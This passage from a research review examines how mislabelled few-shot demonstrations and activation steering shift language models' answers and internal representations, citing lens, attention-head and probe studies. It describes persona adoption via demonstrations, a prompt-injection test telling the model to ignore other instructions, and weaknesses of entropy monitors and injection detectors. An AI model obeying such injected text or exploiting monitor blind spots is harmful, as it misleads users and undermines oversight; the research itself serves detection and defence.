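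At the fifth example, the balance tips and the answer flips. The belief about the Nile stays the same, because labels on examples about copper and whales carry no information about rivers. Belief about the fact and belief about the expected answer are therefore different quantities. Output confidence measures belief about the expected answer, while a truth probe is supposed to measure belief about the fact. The same reasoning applies if the hidden task is a character to play rather than a labelling rule. But the theory describes only inputs and outputs, so it leaves open whether a real network keeps the two beliefs separate.

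The ratio of 3 to 1 could come from the model's own knowledge. If the model is 75% sure of the fact in each demonstration, a wrong label has a probability of 0.25 under truthful answering and 0.75 under swapping. If it were 90% sure, each example would favor swapping by 9 to 1, and it would switch at the third. A model with no knowledge of the facts would never switch. So better knowledge should make a model follow swapped labels sooner. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models followed flipped labels more readily, although their results also depended on how the models had been trained.

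Random labels have a different effect. A correct label favours truthful answering by 3 to 1, so an equal number of right and wrong labels leaves the odds at 1 to 99. This agrees with the small average losses that Min and colleagues measured. Each pair of one right and one wrong label would favour a third possible task, in which the labels are coin tosses, over truthful answering by only 4 to 3. Starting from 1 to 99, this third task would need 16 such pairs to become as likely as truthful answering. The answer would then drift towards 50–50 rather than reverse.

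An instruction to answer truthfully raises the prior, but this delays the switch only slightly. Raising the prior from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the switch from the fifth example to the seventh. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures the value of a task description as the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the error by the same amount. In a regression problem with five unknown numbers, one very precise description is worth about 106 demonstrations to an ideal predictor. If there is a one in ten chance that the description belongs to some other task, its value falls to 4.7 demonstrations, because nothing in the prompt shows whether it applies. When the predictor has 100 demonstrations to check the description against, the value rises to 83.5.

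Pretrained language models underused very precise descriptions when they answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, most came close to the ideal, and the three models tested on unreliable descriptions relied less on descriptions that the demonstrations contradicted. This is reasonable in regression, but it would also lead a model to discount a truthful instruction when someone has filled the prompt with false examples.

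### An equation for the switch

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the theory into an equation that they could fit to real models:

log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α).

The odds are for a target behaviour against its opposite, and the sigmoid of the log odds gives the probability that the model shows the behaviour. N is the number of demonstrations, b is the log of the prior odds, γ scales the evidence from the examples, and α discounts later examples. The remaining term is for activation steering, where m is how strongly the researchers push the residual stream along a direction for the behaviour and a is the effect of each unit of m.

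The worked example is a special case with b = ln(1/99) = −4.60, γ = ln 3 = 1.10 and no discount or steering. The log odds reach zero at N = 4.18, so they become positive with the fifth demonstration. With a discount of α = 0.3, they reach zero at N = 7.7 and become positive with the eighth.

The equation implies S-shaped growth, because evidence accumulates steadily in the log odds but the sigmoid is steep only near the middle. It also implies that the effects of steering and examples add in the log odds. Without a discount, a steering push with a·m = 1.10 has the same effect as one mislabelled demonstration. It raises the probability of swapping from 0.01 to 0.03 with no examples, and from 0.45 to 0.71 with four. A small change in either the prompt or the activations can therefore have a sudden effect on a model that is already near the crossing.

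Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. Each set corresponds to a persona, such as psychopathy or moral nihilism, that the model normally rejects. The demonstrations paired questions with the persona's answers. The team tested 25 numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, and 33 steering strengths, with 100 random prompts for each combination. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at r = 0.98, and predicted crossing points correlated with the actual ones at r = 0.97. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results. The equation also fit Llama-3.1-70B well (r = 0.98), but that model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

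In another test, the model had to classify the sentiment of financial sentences with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" permuted. The equation again fitted well (0.96), though the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas.

These correlations are a weaker test than they appear, because the equation was fitted to neighbouring steering strengths, and many smooth S-shaped curves with four adjustable numbers would probably do well on the ones left out. The team also added the discount α to Bayes' rule because real models learn more slowly than an ideal reasoner who took the examples to be independent, for whom α would be 0. The results therefore support the idea that influences add up in the log odds more than they support exact Bayesian inference. The equation describes averages over many prompts, and it holds only for moderate steering. Beyond a strength of about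 1.5 to 3, depending on the persona, behaviour began to collapse towards chance. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

The equation is more seriously limited for the question of truth because it treats the probability of the answer as the belief in the task and has no term for belief about a fact. Questions about a persona have no factual answer. The sentences in the sentiment test do have a true label, but the test measured the probability of the swapped label, which can't show whether the model still recognized the original sentiment.

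In a side experiment, the team computed the steering direction from prompts that included demonstrations. Its similarity to the direction from bare questions dropped suddenly with the first added example. When rescaled to equal length, the new directions also steered the model more weakly. The team can't yet explain this, but a frozen probe's truth direction, learned from bare questions, might also fit less well once the prompt contains examples.

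### Departures from Bayes' rule

In the worked example, the order of the demonstrations makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same odds in any order. Real models, however, are sensitive to order. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement, the martingale property. If a model generates several further examples and adds them to its prompt, its prediction should not change on average, because those examples contain no new information.

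Falck and colleagues tested for this property in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three synthetic problems. The property held over short runs of generated examples, but in some settings the predictions drifted over longer runs. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

That conclusion applies to data whose order carries no information. Order matters a great deal in ordinary documents, and the small networks that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial documents were also sensitive to it. A model could therefore fail this test even if it were making sensible inferences about the kind of text it learned from. Either way, a fixed ratio per example is only an approximation.

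Models update probabilities much more accurately when they can write out their reasoning. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models eight invented classes of protein, along with the prior and all the probabilities needed to update it after each experiment. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right class was more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, current open models computed nearly exact answers, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal throughout. A model that gives a label straight after "Answer:" can't write out its reasoning first, so the results without reasoning are the better guide to few-shot prompts.

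### Splitting the uncertainty

A model that hesitates after a set of demonstrations may be unsure of the task, of the answer, or of both. Entropy provides a way to separate these. The entropy of a set of probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p, is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. It splits as follows:

H(answer) = average of H(answer | task) + I(answer; task).

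The average is the uncertainty that would remain if the task were known, and the last term, the mutual information, is the uncertainty that comes from the task being unknown.

| Mislabelled demonstrations | Total entropy (bits) | Left if the task were known | Due to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.04 |

In the worked example, total uncertainty doubles near the switch and then returns almost to its starting level. A monitor that checks only for high entropy would be triggered at four examples but miss the problem at eight, when the model confidently gives the wrong answer.

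Researchers usually call the average entropy "aleatoric" uncertainty, meaning that more data would not remove it, and the mutual information "epistemic" uncertainty, meaning that more data would. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) and *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) both use the terms this way. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines epistemic uncertainty as the part that comes from having too few examples. The names fit the Nile case poorly, because the 0.47 bits counted as aleatoric come from not knowing a fact about the river.

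Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, reverse the two names. They reason that variation between demonstrations is variation in the data, so they call the mutual information aleatoric and the average entropy epistemic. They cite Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, for the mutual information, but Wimmer and colleagues describe it as the common measure of epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues also question both measures and the idea of adding them.

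The estimation method causes a further problem. Ling and colleagues can't observe the hidden task, so they run the same question with several sets of demonstrations. To measure disagreement between the sets, they subtract the average entropy of the separate sets from the entropy of the pooled answers. If every set contained four mislabelled examples and produced the same probability, 0.54, the method would find no disagreement, even though more than half of the uncertainty would be about the task. The method separates uncertainty within a typical prompt from disagreement between prompts, and the usual names for these two quantities don't describe them well.

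Hesitation and disagreement are both still useful. For Llama 2 70B on film reviews, hesitation predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.851 and disagreement with an AUROC of 0.697. Each prompt in this test included at least one example of each class. For Llama 2 13B, hesitation also distinguished prompts whose demonstrations came from an unrelated task, with an AUROC of 0.941.

Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, keep the usual names and look for a representation of the task inside the network. They identify 20 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) whose output from unshuffled examples does most to restore the right answer when the example labels are shuffled. They add up these heads' outputs for a given prompt, insert the sum a third of the way through the layers, and treat the entropy of the resulting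 answer as the uncertainty left once the task is known.

This estimate rose as the team flipped more of the example labels. In Llama 2 70B, its rank correlation with the share of flipped labels was 0.798 on questions about word meanings, compared with 0.734 for the plain entropy of the output. On news topics, the plain entropy had the higher correlation (0.767 compared with 0.731), so looking inside the network added little here. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that reading the inserted vector as a belief about the task is an interpretation.

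### What many examples do to uncertainty

The largest of these studies on the number of examples, *Uncertainty Unveiled* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), uses the method of Ling and colleagues. It tested three models without instruction tuning: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Qwen1.5-7B. The models saw up to 128 examples on three easy tasks, which covered news topics (AG News), film reviews (SST-2) and everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA). They saw up to 240 on three harder puzzles about the order of three, five or seven objects. For each question, the team generated ten candidate outputs and used six sets of demonstrations to split the entropy.

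The table gives the percentage of questions on which total uncertainty clearly fell or rose, compared with a prompt of four examples.

| Task and number of examples | Llama: fell / rose | Mistral: fell / rose | Qwen: fell / rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 128 | 90.8 / 8.65 | 78.8 / 16.45 | 83.8 / 12.6 |
| SST-2, 128 | 92.1 / 5.6 | 90.0 / 8.6 | 71.8 / 2.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, 128 | 81.2 / 16.6 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 15.0 / 72.6 |
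| Three objects, 240 | 62.3 / 34.5 | 81.6 / 9.6 | 36.0 / 60.8 |
| Five objects, 240 | 83.8 / 13.1 | 79.2 / 15.4 | 69.2 / 15.4 |
| Seven objects, 240 | 83.3 / 15.3 | 96.5 / 1.2 | 52.5 / 45.3 |

Uncertainty usually fell, but Qwen became less certain on most CommonsenseQA and three-object questions. The puzzles also needed far more examples. With 40 examples of the three-object puzzle, Llama's uncertainty rose on 51.2% of questions and fell on 38.1%.

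Lower uncertainty often came with higher accuracy. Llama's accuracy on AG News rose 15.8 points from the questions on which it became more certain and fell 0.4 points from the others. But Mistral became more certain on nearly every seven-object question with no recorded change in accuracy. These question-level figures warrant some caution because, in two other cells of the published tables, the shares of questions on which uncertainty fell and rose add up to more than 100%. Greater certainty also does not guarantee better calibration. In earlier work, calibration often worsened with the first few examples.

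With more examples, Llama's uncertainty became better at ranking wrong answers above correct ones. Its AUROC for predicting errors on CommonsenseQA rose from 0.563 with one example to 0.798 with 128, and on AG News it rose from 0.686 to 0.837. The other two models' final AUROC on CommonsenseQA was close to their starting values.

Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in uncertainty mainly to its "epistemic" part, and conclude that the examples supply knowledge about the task. But they follow earlier work in swapping the standard names, so their "epistemic" part is the uncertainty within a typical prompt, which is usually called aleatoric. Their results for two larger, instruction-tuned models also show that this part is not always the main one.

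| Model and task | Examples | Total | Hesitation ("epistemic") | Disagreement ("aleatoric") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, AG News | 2 → 256 | 0.148 → 0.065 | 0.057 → 0.026 | 0.091 → 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, five objects | 1 → 240 | 0.345 → 0.245 | 0.229 → 0.124 | 0.116 → 0.121 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AG News | 2 → 128 | 0.220 → 0.049 | 0.151 → 0.018 | 0.069 → 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, five objects | 1 → 120 | 0.353 → 0.202 | 0.121 → 0.082 | 0.232 → 0.120 |

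In the top and bottom rows, most of the fall came from lower disagreement, meaning that the choice of examples mattered less once there were many of them.

A test with repeated examples better supports the idea that the examples supply information. Wang and colleagues filled Llama's prompt with copies of the same 4 or 10 examples and compared this with adding new ones. Only new examples reduced the model's uncertainty. Bayesian reasoning predicts this result because a copy adds no new evidence. The result also means that N in Bigelow and colleagues' equation should be the number of distinct examples.

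The team applied the logit lens at the answer position, twice per layer, to find out how the uncertainty falls. In one CommonsenseQA question whose answer was E, Mistral's most probable option changed from layer to layer when the prompt had four examples, and its final answer was wrong. With 32 or more examples, the probability of E rose from about layer 22 and stayed highest from there on. This is a single illustrative case, but it suggests that the examples affect the later part of the computation as well as the final step.

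The paper's general explanation is weaker. It attributes the lower uncertainty to a wider gap between the logits of the right answer and the other options, and to larger logits overall. But a uniform increase would have no effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 3 to every logit multiplies every exponential by e³, and the factor cancels. Larger logits for the answer options could lower uncertainty only if they rose relative to those for the rest of the vocabulary, which the reported averages do not establish.

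The gaps do not fit the explanation either. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's largest logit rose from 24.98 with four examples to 28.01 with 128, while the average gap shrank from 2.86 to 2.53. With only two options, the smaller gap would lower the leading answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.93, yet Llama's uncertainty fell on 81.2% of the questions. Qwen's average gap widened from 3.51 to 3.76, yet its uncertainty rose on 72.6%. The average gap can shrink while uncertainty falls on most questions if the gap shrinks a lot on a few questions where it was already wide. Explaining the change in uncertainty would therefore require the gap for each question.

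## Layer-by-layer evidence from mislabelled demonstrations

If a network represents what is true separately from what answer is expected, a middle layer might favour the true label even when the final answer is wrong. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used the logit lens to look for such layers. They suspected that a model shown mislabelled examples still represents the right answer internally, and gives the wrong one because it imitates the examples. Several later studies start from their experiment, which used only models from 2023 or earlier.

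### Eleven models, four kinds of labels

Eight of the models had no instruction tuning and ranged from Pythia-410M to GPT-NeoX-20B, including GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. The other three were instruction-tuned versions of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The team used 14 text-classification datasets on subjects such as sentiment, hate speech and news topics, plus a toy task called Unnatural, in which the model sorts words into animals, sports and plants. For each model and dataset, they built 1,000 prompts with up to 40 demonstrations (20 for GPT2-XL, which accepts shorter prompts). The demonstration labels were all correct, all swapped by one consistent rule, random, or half correct and half swapped.

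They scored answers by calibrated accuracy, which corrects for a model's general preference for one label. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.90 and 0.85 for two true statements, and 0.80 and 0.75 for two false ones. It answers "true" every time, so its ordinary accuracy is 50%. Calibrated accuracy uses the median probability, 0.825, as the threshold for "true", so the model scores 100%. Like AUROC, it can be high when the model ranks the statements correctly, even if some of its answers are wrong.

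With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's calibrated accuracy was 0.28 lower with swapped labels than with correct ones, 0.15 lower with random labels, and 0.12 lower with half-correct labels. GPT-J was following the examples, not just making random errors. On tasks with more than two classes, it chose the label that the swap called for about twice as often with 40 demonstrations as at the start.

The team then applied the logit lens at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the demonstrations were right or wrong. At what they call the critical layer, the two split, and accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with swapped ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, when defined as the point where the gap reaches half its final size. It came at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and at layers 13–17 in Llama 2 7B.

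Halawi and colleagues call the later decline "overthinking", because the model would do better if it stopped early. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses the same word for something else: models that keep writing out their reasoning after they have reached their final answer.

To find out which parts of the network cause the decline, the team removed either the late layers or only one component of each. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP, a block that processes each token separately. The table gives average calibrated accuracy in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

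| Model and labels | Full model | No late layers | No late attention heads | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, swapped | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J, correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL, swapped | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL, correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX, swapped | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

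In GPT-J, removing everything after layer 16 recovered 10 points under swapped labels and lost about 1.5 under correct ones. Removing only the attention heads in those layers did just as well, so the damage came from information that the late layers draw from the demonstrations. GPT-NeoX is the exception, since removing its late layers gained less than one standard error and removing only its late heads did not help.

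For each of the 11 models, stopping early beat using every layer on at least 11 of 16 tasks (the 14 datasets and two artificial ones). But the cut-off varied by model, from layer 5 to layer 36. If the team chose it after seeing the results, these counts somewhat overstate the benefit.

### False induction heads

Researchers already knew that some attention heads copy tokens from earlier in the text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes the basic kind, the induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that this token will come next. After a text mentions "Marie Curie", the head raises the probability of "Curie" the next time "Marie" appears.

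Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do something similar with wrong labels. A false induction head, by their definition, has three properties:

- It attends to the labels of earlier demonstrations.
- It attends mainly to labels that follow inputs of the same class as the question.
- It raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

In one prompt from the Unnatural dataset, "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" were labelled "sport". When the model reached "beet", a false induction head attended to those three labels and made "sport" more likely. Such a head has to pick out the earlier vegetables, so the wrong answer it promotes depends on a correct classification.

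The team combined the first two properties in a score:

score = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1).

With three labels, a head that gives 0.6 of its attention to same-class labels and a total of 0.1 to labels of the other two classes scores 0.6 − 0.1/2 = 0.55. A head that gives 0.3 to each class's labels scores 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

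The researchers then set the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, to zero. This closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels, averaged over the 14 datasets, and lowered accuracy with correct labels by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap. The five highest-scoring heads also had the third property, raising the logit of the swapped label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one, compared with an average difference of −0.04 for random sets of five.

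The result is fairly convincing because the team chose the heads on the toy task alone, so they can't have fitted the choice to the 14 datasets. The explanation is still partial, because more than 60% of the gap remained. The same removal closed only 31% of the gap for random labels and 15% for half-correct ones. On several datasets, half-correct labels did more harm after the removal than before. This may be because setting a head to zero puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, which can lower accuracy by itself.

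### What a better middle layer shows

A middle layer can score higher than the final layer without encoding the correct answer. If the demonstrations swap the labels in a two-class task, a model that follows the swap perfectly scores 0% against the true labels, while a middle layer with no information about the answer scores 50% by chance. This difference would look like overthinking.

Comparing the same layer under correct and swapped labels is more informative. When the team cut GPT-J off after layer 16, it scored 64.0% with correct labels and 47.7% with swapped ones. So 16 points of the original 28-point gap were already present at layer 16, and the late layers accounted for only about 42% of the gap. Before the critical layers there is hardly any gap, but accuracy also tends to be lower. GPT-J therefore has no layer where the lens gives the full accuracy of the correct prompts despite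 swapped labels.

Some middle layers do pass the stricter test of beating chance, as GPT-J's did on the film reviews in SST-2. But the effect depended on the wording of the prompt. With swapped labels, accuracy rose and then fell for ten of the 15 SST-2 prompt formats but not for four others, and the remaining format gave poor results even with correct labels. Without calibration, the early-layer results were much noisier and fell to chance on some datasets. A developer who wants to read the true answer from a middle layer would need comparable prompts to set the cut-off.

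Overthinking also occurred with correct demonstrations. The team reports that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even with these demonstrations, so false labels do not explain all of the benefit of stopping early.

### Withheld answer or intermediate step?

If a middle layer favours the right label, this preference may be a belief that the model fails to express, or it may be one step in a task that the model is doing correctly. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) argue for the second interpretation in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, using sums that are off by one. After examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, a model that has picked up the pattern answers 3+3 with 7.

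After 16 examples of off-by-one addition, Google's Gemma-2 9B gave the ordinary sum plus 1 in 86% of cases. Researchers found six attention heads in late layers that carry the extra step of adding 1, and replaced their outputs with those from a prompt of ordinary sums. The model then gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The model seems to compute the ordinary sum and then add 1, which people wouldn't usually describe as knowing that the ordinary sum is the answer and saying something else.

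Ye and colleagues apply this to the earlier experiment. In their reading, when the labels are swapped, the model first classifies the text and then relabels it, and the false induction heads do the relabelling. The Bayesian account in the previous section would also lead us to expect this from a model that has inferred a swapped-label task.

Halawi and colleagues considered a version of this objection. They argued that if the model only learned new names for the classes, meaningless names should give the same pattern across layers. They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on SST-2 and found that the middle layers did no better than chance, so they concluded that the real meaning of the labels matters. But the test doesn't rule out relabelling, because a network that first represents the answer as "positive" and later converts it to "A" would also be at chance in the middle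 layers if the lens compares only "A" with "B".

The results with random labels are better evidence against a pure relabelling account, because random labels contain no rule to apply. The late layers still lowered accuracy, which fits attention heads that copy the labels of similar examples. The model may well both relabel and copy, with copying having more effect when the labels are inconsistent.

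The choice between the two readings matters in practice. The six heads in Gemma also helped with a letter-shifting cipher and addition in base 8, so if a developer disabled such heads to make a model more truthful, the model could lose the ability to follow unusual but legitimate instructions.

### What the lens misses

The logit lens applies the final output step to a vector that the network has not finished processing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the resulting predictions can be badly misleading. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently gave some tokens too much probability and others too little until very near the end of the network.

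Their remedy, the tuned lens, first translates the middle layer into the format of the last one:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A·h + b).

Here h is the residual-stream vector at one layer, and A and b are a matrix and a vector learned for that layer. Training adjusts A and b so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final output on ordinary text, while the network stays fixed. Training the lens requires no labels for which answers are true. This is an advantage over a probe, which can learn from its labels a distinction that the model never uses.

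The correction matters well beyond the first few layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the two lenses on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. At the fourth layer, the top prediction was right 5.0% of the time with the logit lens and 11.7% with the tuned lens. At the seventh, the figures were 10.8% and 19.0%, and at the last layer both were 39.0%. Similar early curves for right and wrong demonstrations could therefore mean that the demonstrations have had no effect yet, or that the lens is too weak to detect one.

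The tuned lens reproduced overthinking in BLOOM-560M and two sizes of GPT-Neo, three models where the logit lens fails. On SICK, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy under wrong demonstrations peaked at about 0.40–0.45 in an early layer and then fell to chance, which is 0.33 with three labels. The middle layers therefore held some information about the right answer, but not much.

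Even a tuned lens shows only the next-token prediction, and wrong examples can affect a network in earlier layers than those where they change that prediction. Jiao and colleagues had models infer an arithmetic operation from examples, one of which followed a different operation. Probes trained to recognize each operation detected the wrong one in the early-to-middle layers. The logit lens showed almost no probability for either operation until the late layers. In the last layer shown, the right operation had a probability of 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22, compared with 0.53 and 0.00 when all the examples agreed.

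This means that a critical layer found with the lens marks where the examples affect the prediction, and they may have entered the computation well before. It does not show that the model believed the wrong rule early on, since the prompt did contain an example of it. Removing heads also suggested separate early and late steps. Jiao and colleagues found that some early-to-middle heads were especially sensitive to the corrupted example, while some late heads shifted support to the wrong rule. Disabling a few of either kind improved accuracy by up to about 10% in relative terms, though in Qwen3-4B the gain stayed below 2%.

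Conversely, the lens's prediction could flip to the wrong label while a truth probe at the same layer stayed unmoved.

### Newer models

The basic pattern has held up in somewhat newer models. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, along with versions of each trained to give better predictions from middle layers. They report overthinking on all eight of their classification tasks.

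They turned the finding into a safeguard. The model answers from the first layer at which its top label passes a confidence threshold. If no layer does, it answers the question without the demonstrations. They choose the threshold on separate calibration data, so that the average loss compared with using no demonstrations stays below a set limit. They had to forbid stopping in the first half of the network because early layers were often overconfident in wrong answers. So even when a middle layer is more accurate than the final one on average, its confidence can be an unsafe guide to individual answers. The guarantee also covers only average performance on prompts like those in the calibration data, and an attacker would look for a prompt unlike those.

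*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a more dramatic result that is harder to interpret. Liu gave six base models eight demonstrations all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or lower in every model, compared with 51–86% with balanced labels. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy measured with the logit lens was about 100% at layers 9–11 for both kinds of prompt. It then fell to 0% by layer 14 with the "cat" labels, and ended at 49% with balanced labels. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

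But the test scored only descriptions of dogs, so a middle layer that favoured "dog" for every input would also score 100%. This is a serious possibility because accuracy also fell from 100% to about the level of guessing with the balanced prompts, whose labels were not misleading. Liu argues that using the same lens on both kinds of prompt controls for such a bias. That control supports conclusions about differences between the two conditions, but they did not differ at layers 9–11.

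Liu's interventions are stronger evidence about how the labels affect the model's answer. Copying the attention outputs of five layers from a balanced prompt into the "cat" prompt restored 89% of the lost probability of "dog". In Pythia-1B, three layers were enough to restore 98%. Zeroing the heads that most promoted the label in Pythia-1B did not help, whereas removing false induction heads in GPT-J did. When the examples had five different nonsense words as labels, models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog", which copying a single false label can't explain.

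Two instruction-tuned models showed the same failure when Liu gave them plain text. But with the usual chat formatting, the accuracy gap shrank to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the order reversed in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. False context may also act through different heads in a conversation. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's stated opinion to the answer, and none of them met the criteria for an induction head.

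None of these later studies looked inside a model with more than 9 billion weights. Current frontier models are far larger, have much more training after pretraining and usually reason in writing before they answer, so it is not known where any critical layer in them would be. The general finding that attention in late layers brings example labels into the answer is the most likely to carry over.

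### Detecting injected prompts

If misleading context changes how a prediction develops across layers, a monitor might detect the context by tracking the prediction from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues tested this on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads. They gave Pythia 12B few-shot prompts from nine tasks. In the attacked version, they appended a message telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

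The team used the tuned lens to compute the log-probability of every possible answer at each layer, and joined these numbers into one list per prompt. They trained standard outlier detectors on lists from normal prompts only, with no attacks. As a baseline, they measured how far the full vector at one middle layer lay from its usual range. The table gives the AUROC on five of the tasks, using local outlier factor for both lenses.

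| Task | Accuracy, normal → attacked | Tuned lens | Logit lens | One-layer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned-lens detector and the baseline were both nearly perfect on five of the nine tasks. The tuned-lens detector was clearly better only on ARC-Challenge, and it did worse on two tasks. Following the prediction from layer to layer therefore added little to reading the whole vector once. On SciQ, the attack reduced the model's accuracy by a third, but the tuned-lens detector was not much better than guessing.

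The test was also easier than a real deployment. Every attacked prompt contained the same unusual sentence, and the team included no prompts with a harmless sentence in the same place, so a detector that reacts to any unfamiliar text would have scored just as well. The experiment did not test mislabelled demonstrations, which look much more like ordinary few-shot prompts.

A simpler monitor, which flags predictions that settle late, would not reliably identify individual errors. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens to measure the layer at which the top answer stops changing, in models including Llama 3 8B and Mistral. Wrong answers tended to settle later, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3.

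## Probe evidence: prompts with wrong examples or false passages

Probes can pick up information that the logit lens misses, so they are better for checking whether a model still separates true from false after seeing wrong examples. Most experiments that tried this used truth probes, which score a given statement or answer. Researchers have much less evidence on correctness probes, which score the model's own answer.

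### The first tests

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a truth probe that needs no labels, so that it could work even where people can't check the answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". Exactly one of them is true. CCS therefore trains a linear probe whose probabilities for the two statements, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to about 1 and stay away from 0.5. For each pair it minimizes

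[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1 but give a loss of 0.25, because the second term penalizes scores that favor neither answer. The probability of "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 for the first pair. Before training, the team subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the activation of each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the word.

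One experiment tested whether the probe would stay accurate after misleading text by putting seven questions with absurd answers before each prompt. One answer was that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten datasets, without and with this prefix.

| Model | Model's answers | CCS probe | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 | 89.8 → 90.1 |
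| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 | 84.6 → 86.3 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 | 86.1 → 86.3 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 | 78.1 → 79.1 |
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 |

Only UnifiedQA, a model built to answer questions, gave much worse answers after the prefix. Both probes stayed accurate on its encoder, the part that processes the prompt, which is where the figures above come from. On the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers.

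The wrong answers in the prefix may not have caused the drop. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and they suggest that the unfamiliar text may itself have reduced accuracy. After the prefix with wrong answers, many of UnifiedQA's most likely next words for film reviews were numbers, which several of the absurd answers also contained. Similarly, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), truthful examples made Qwen3 32B's answers more honest, but most of the gain came from filling the context and little from their content.

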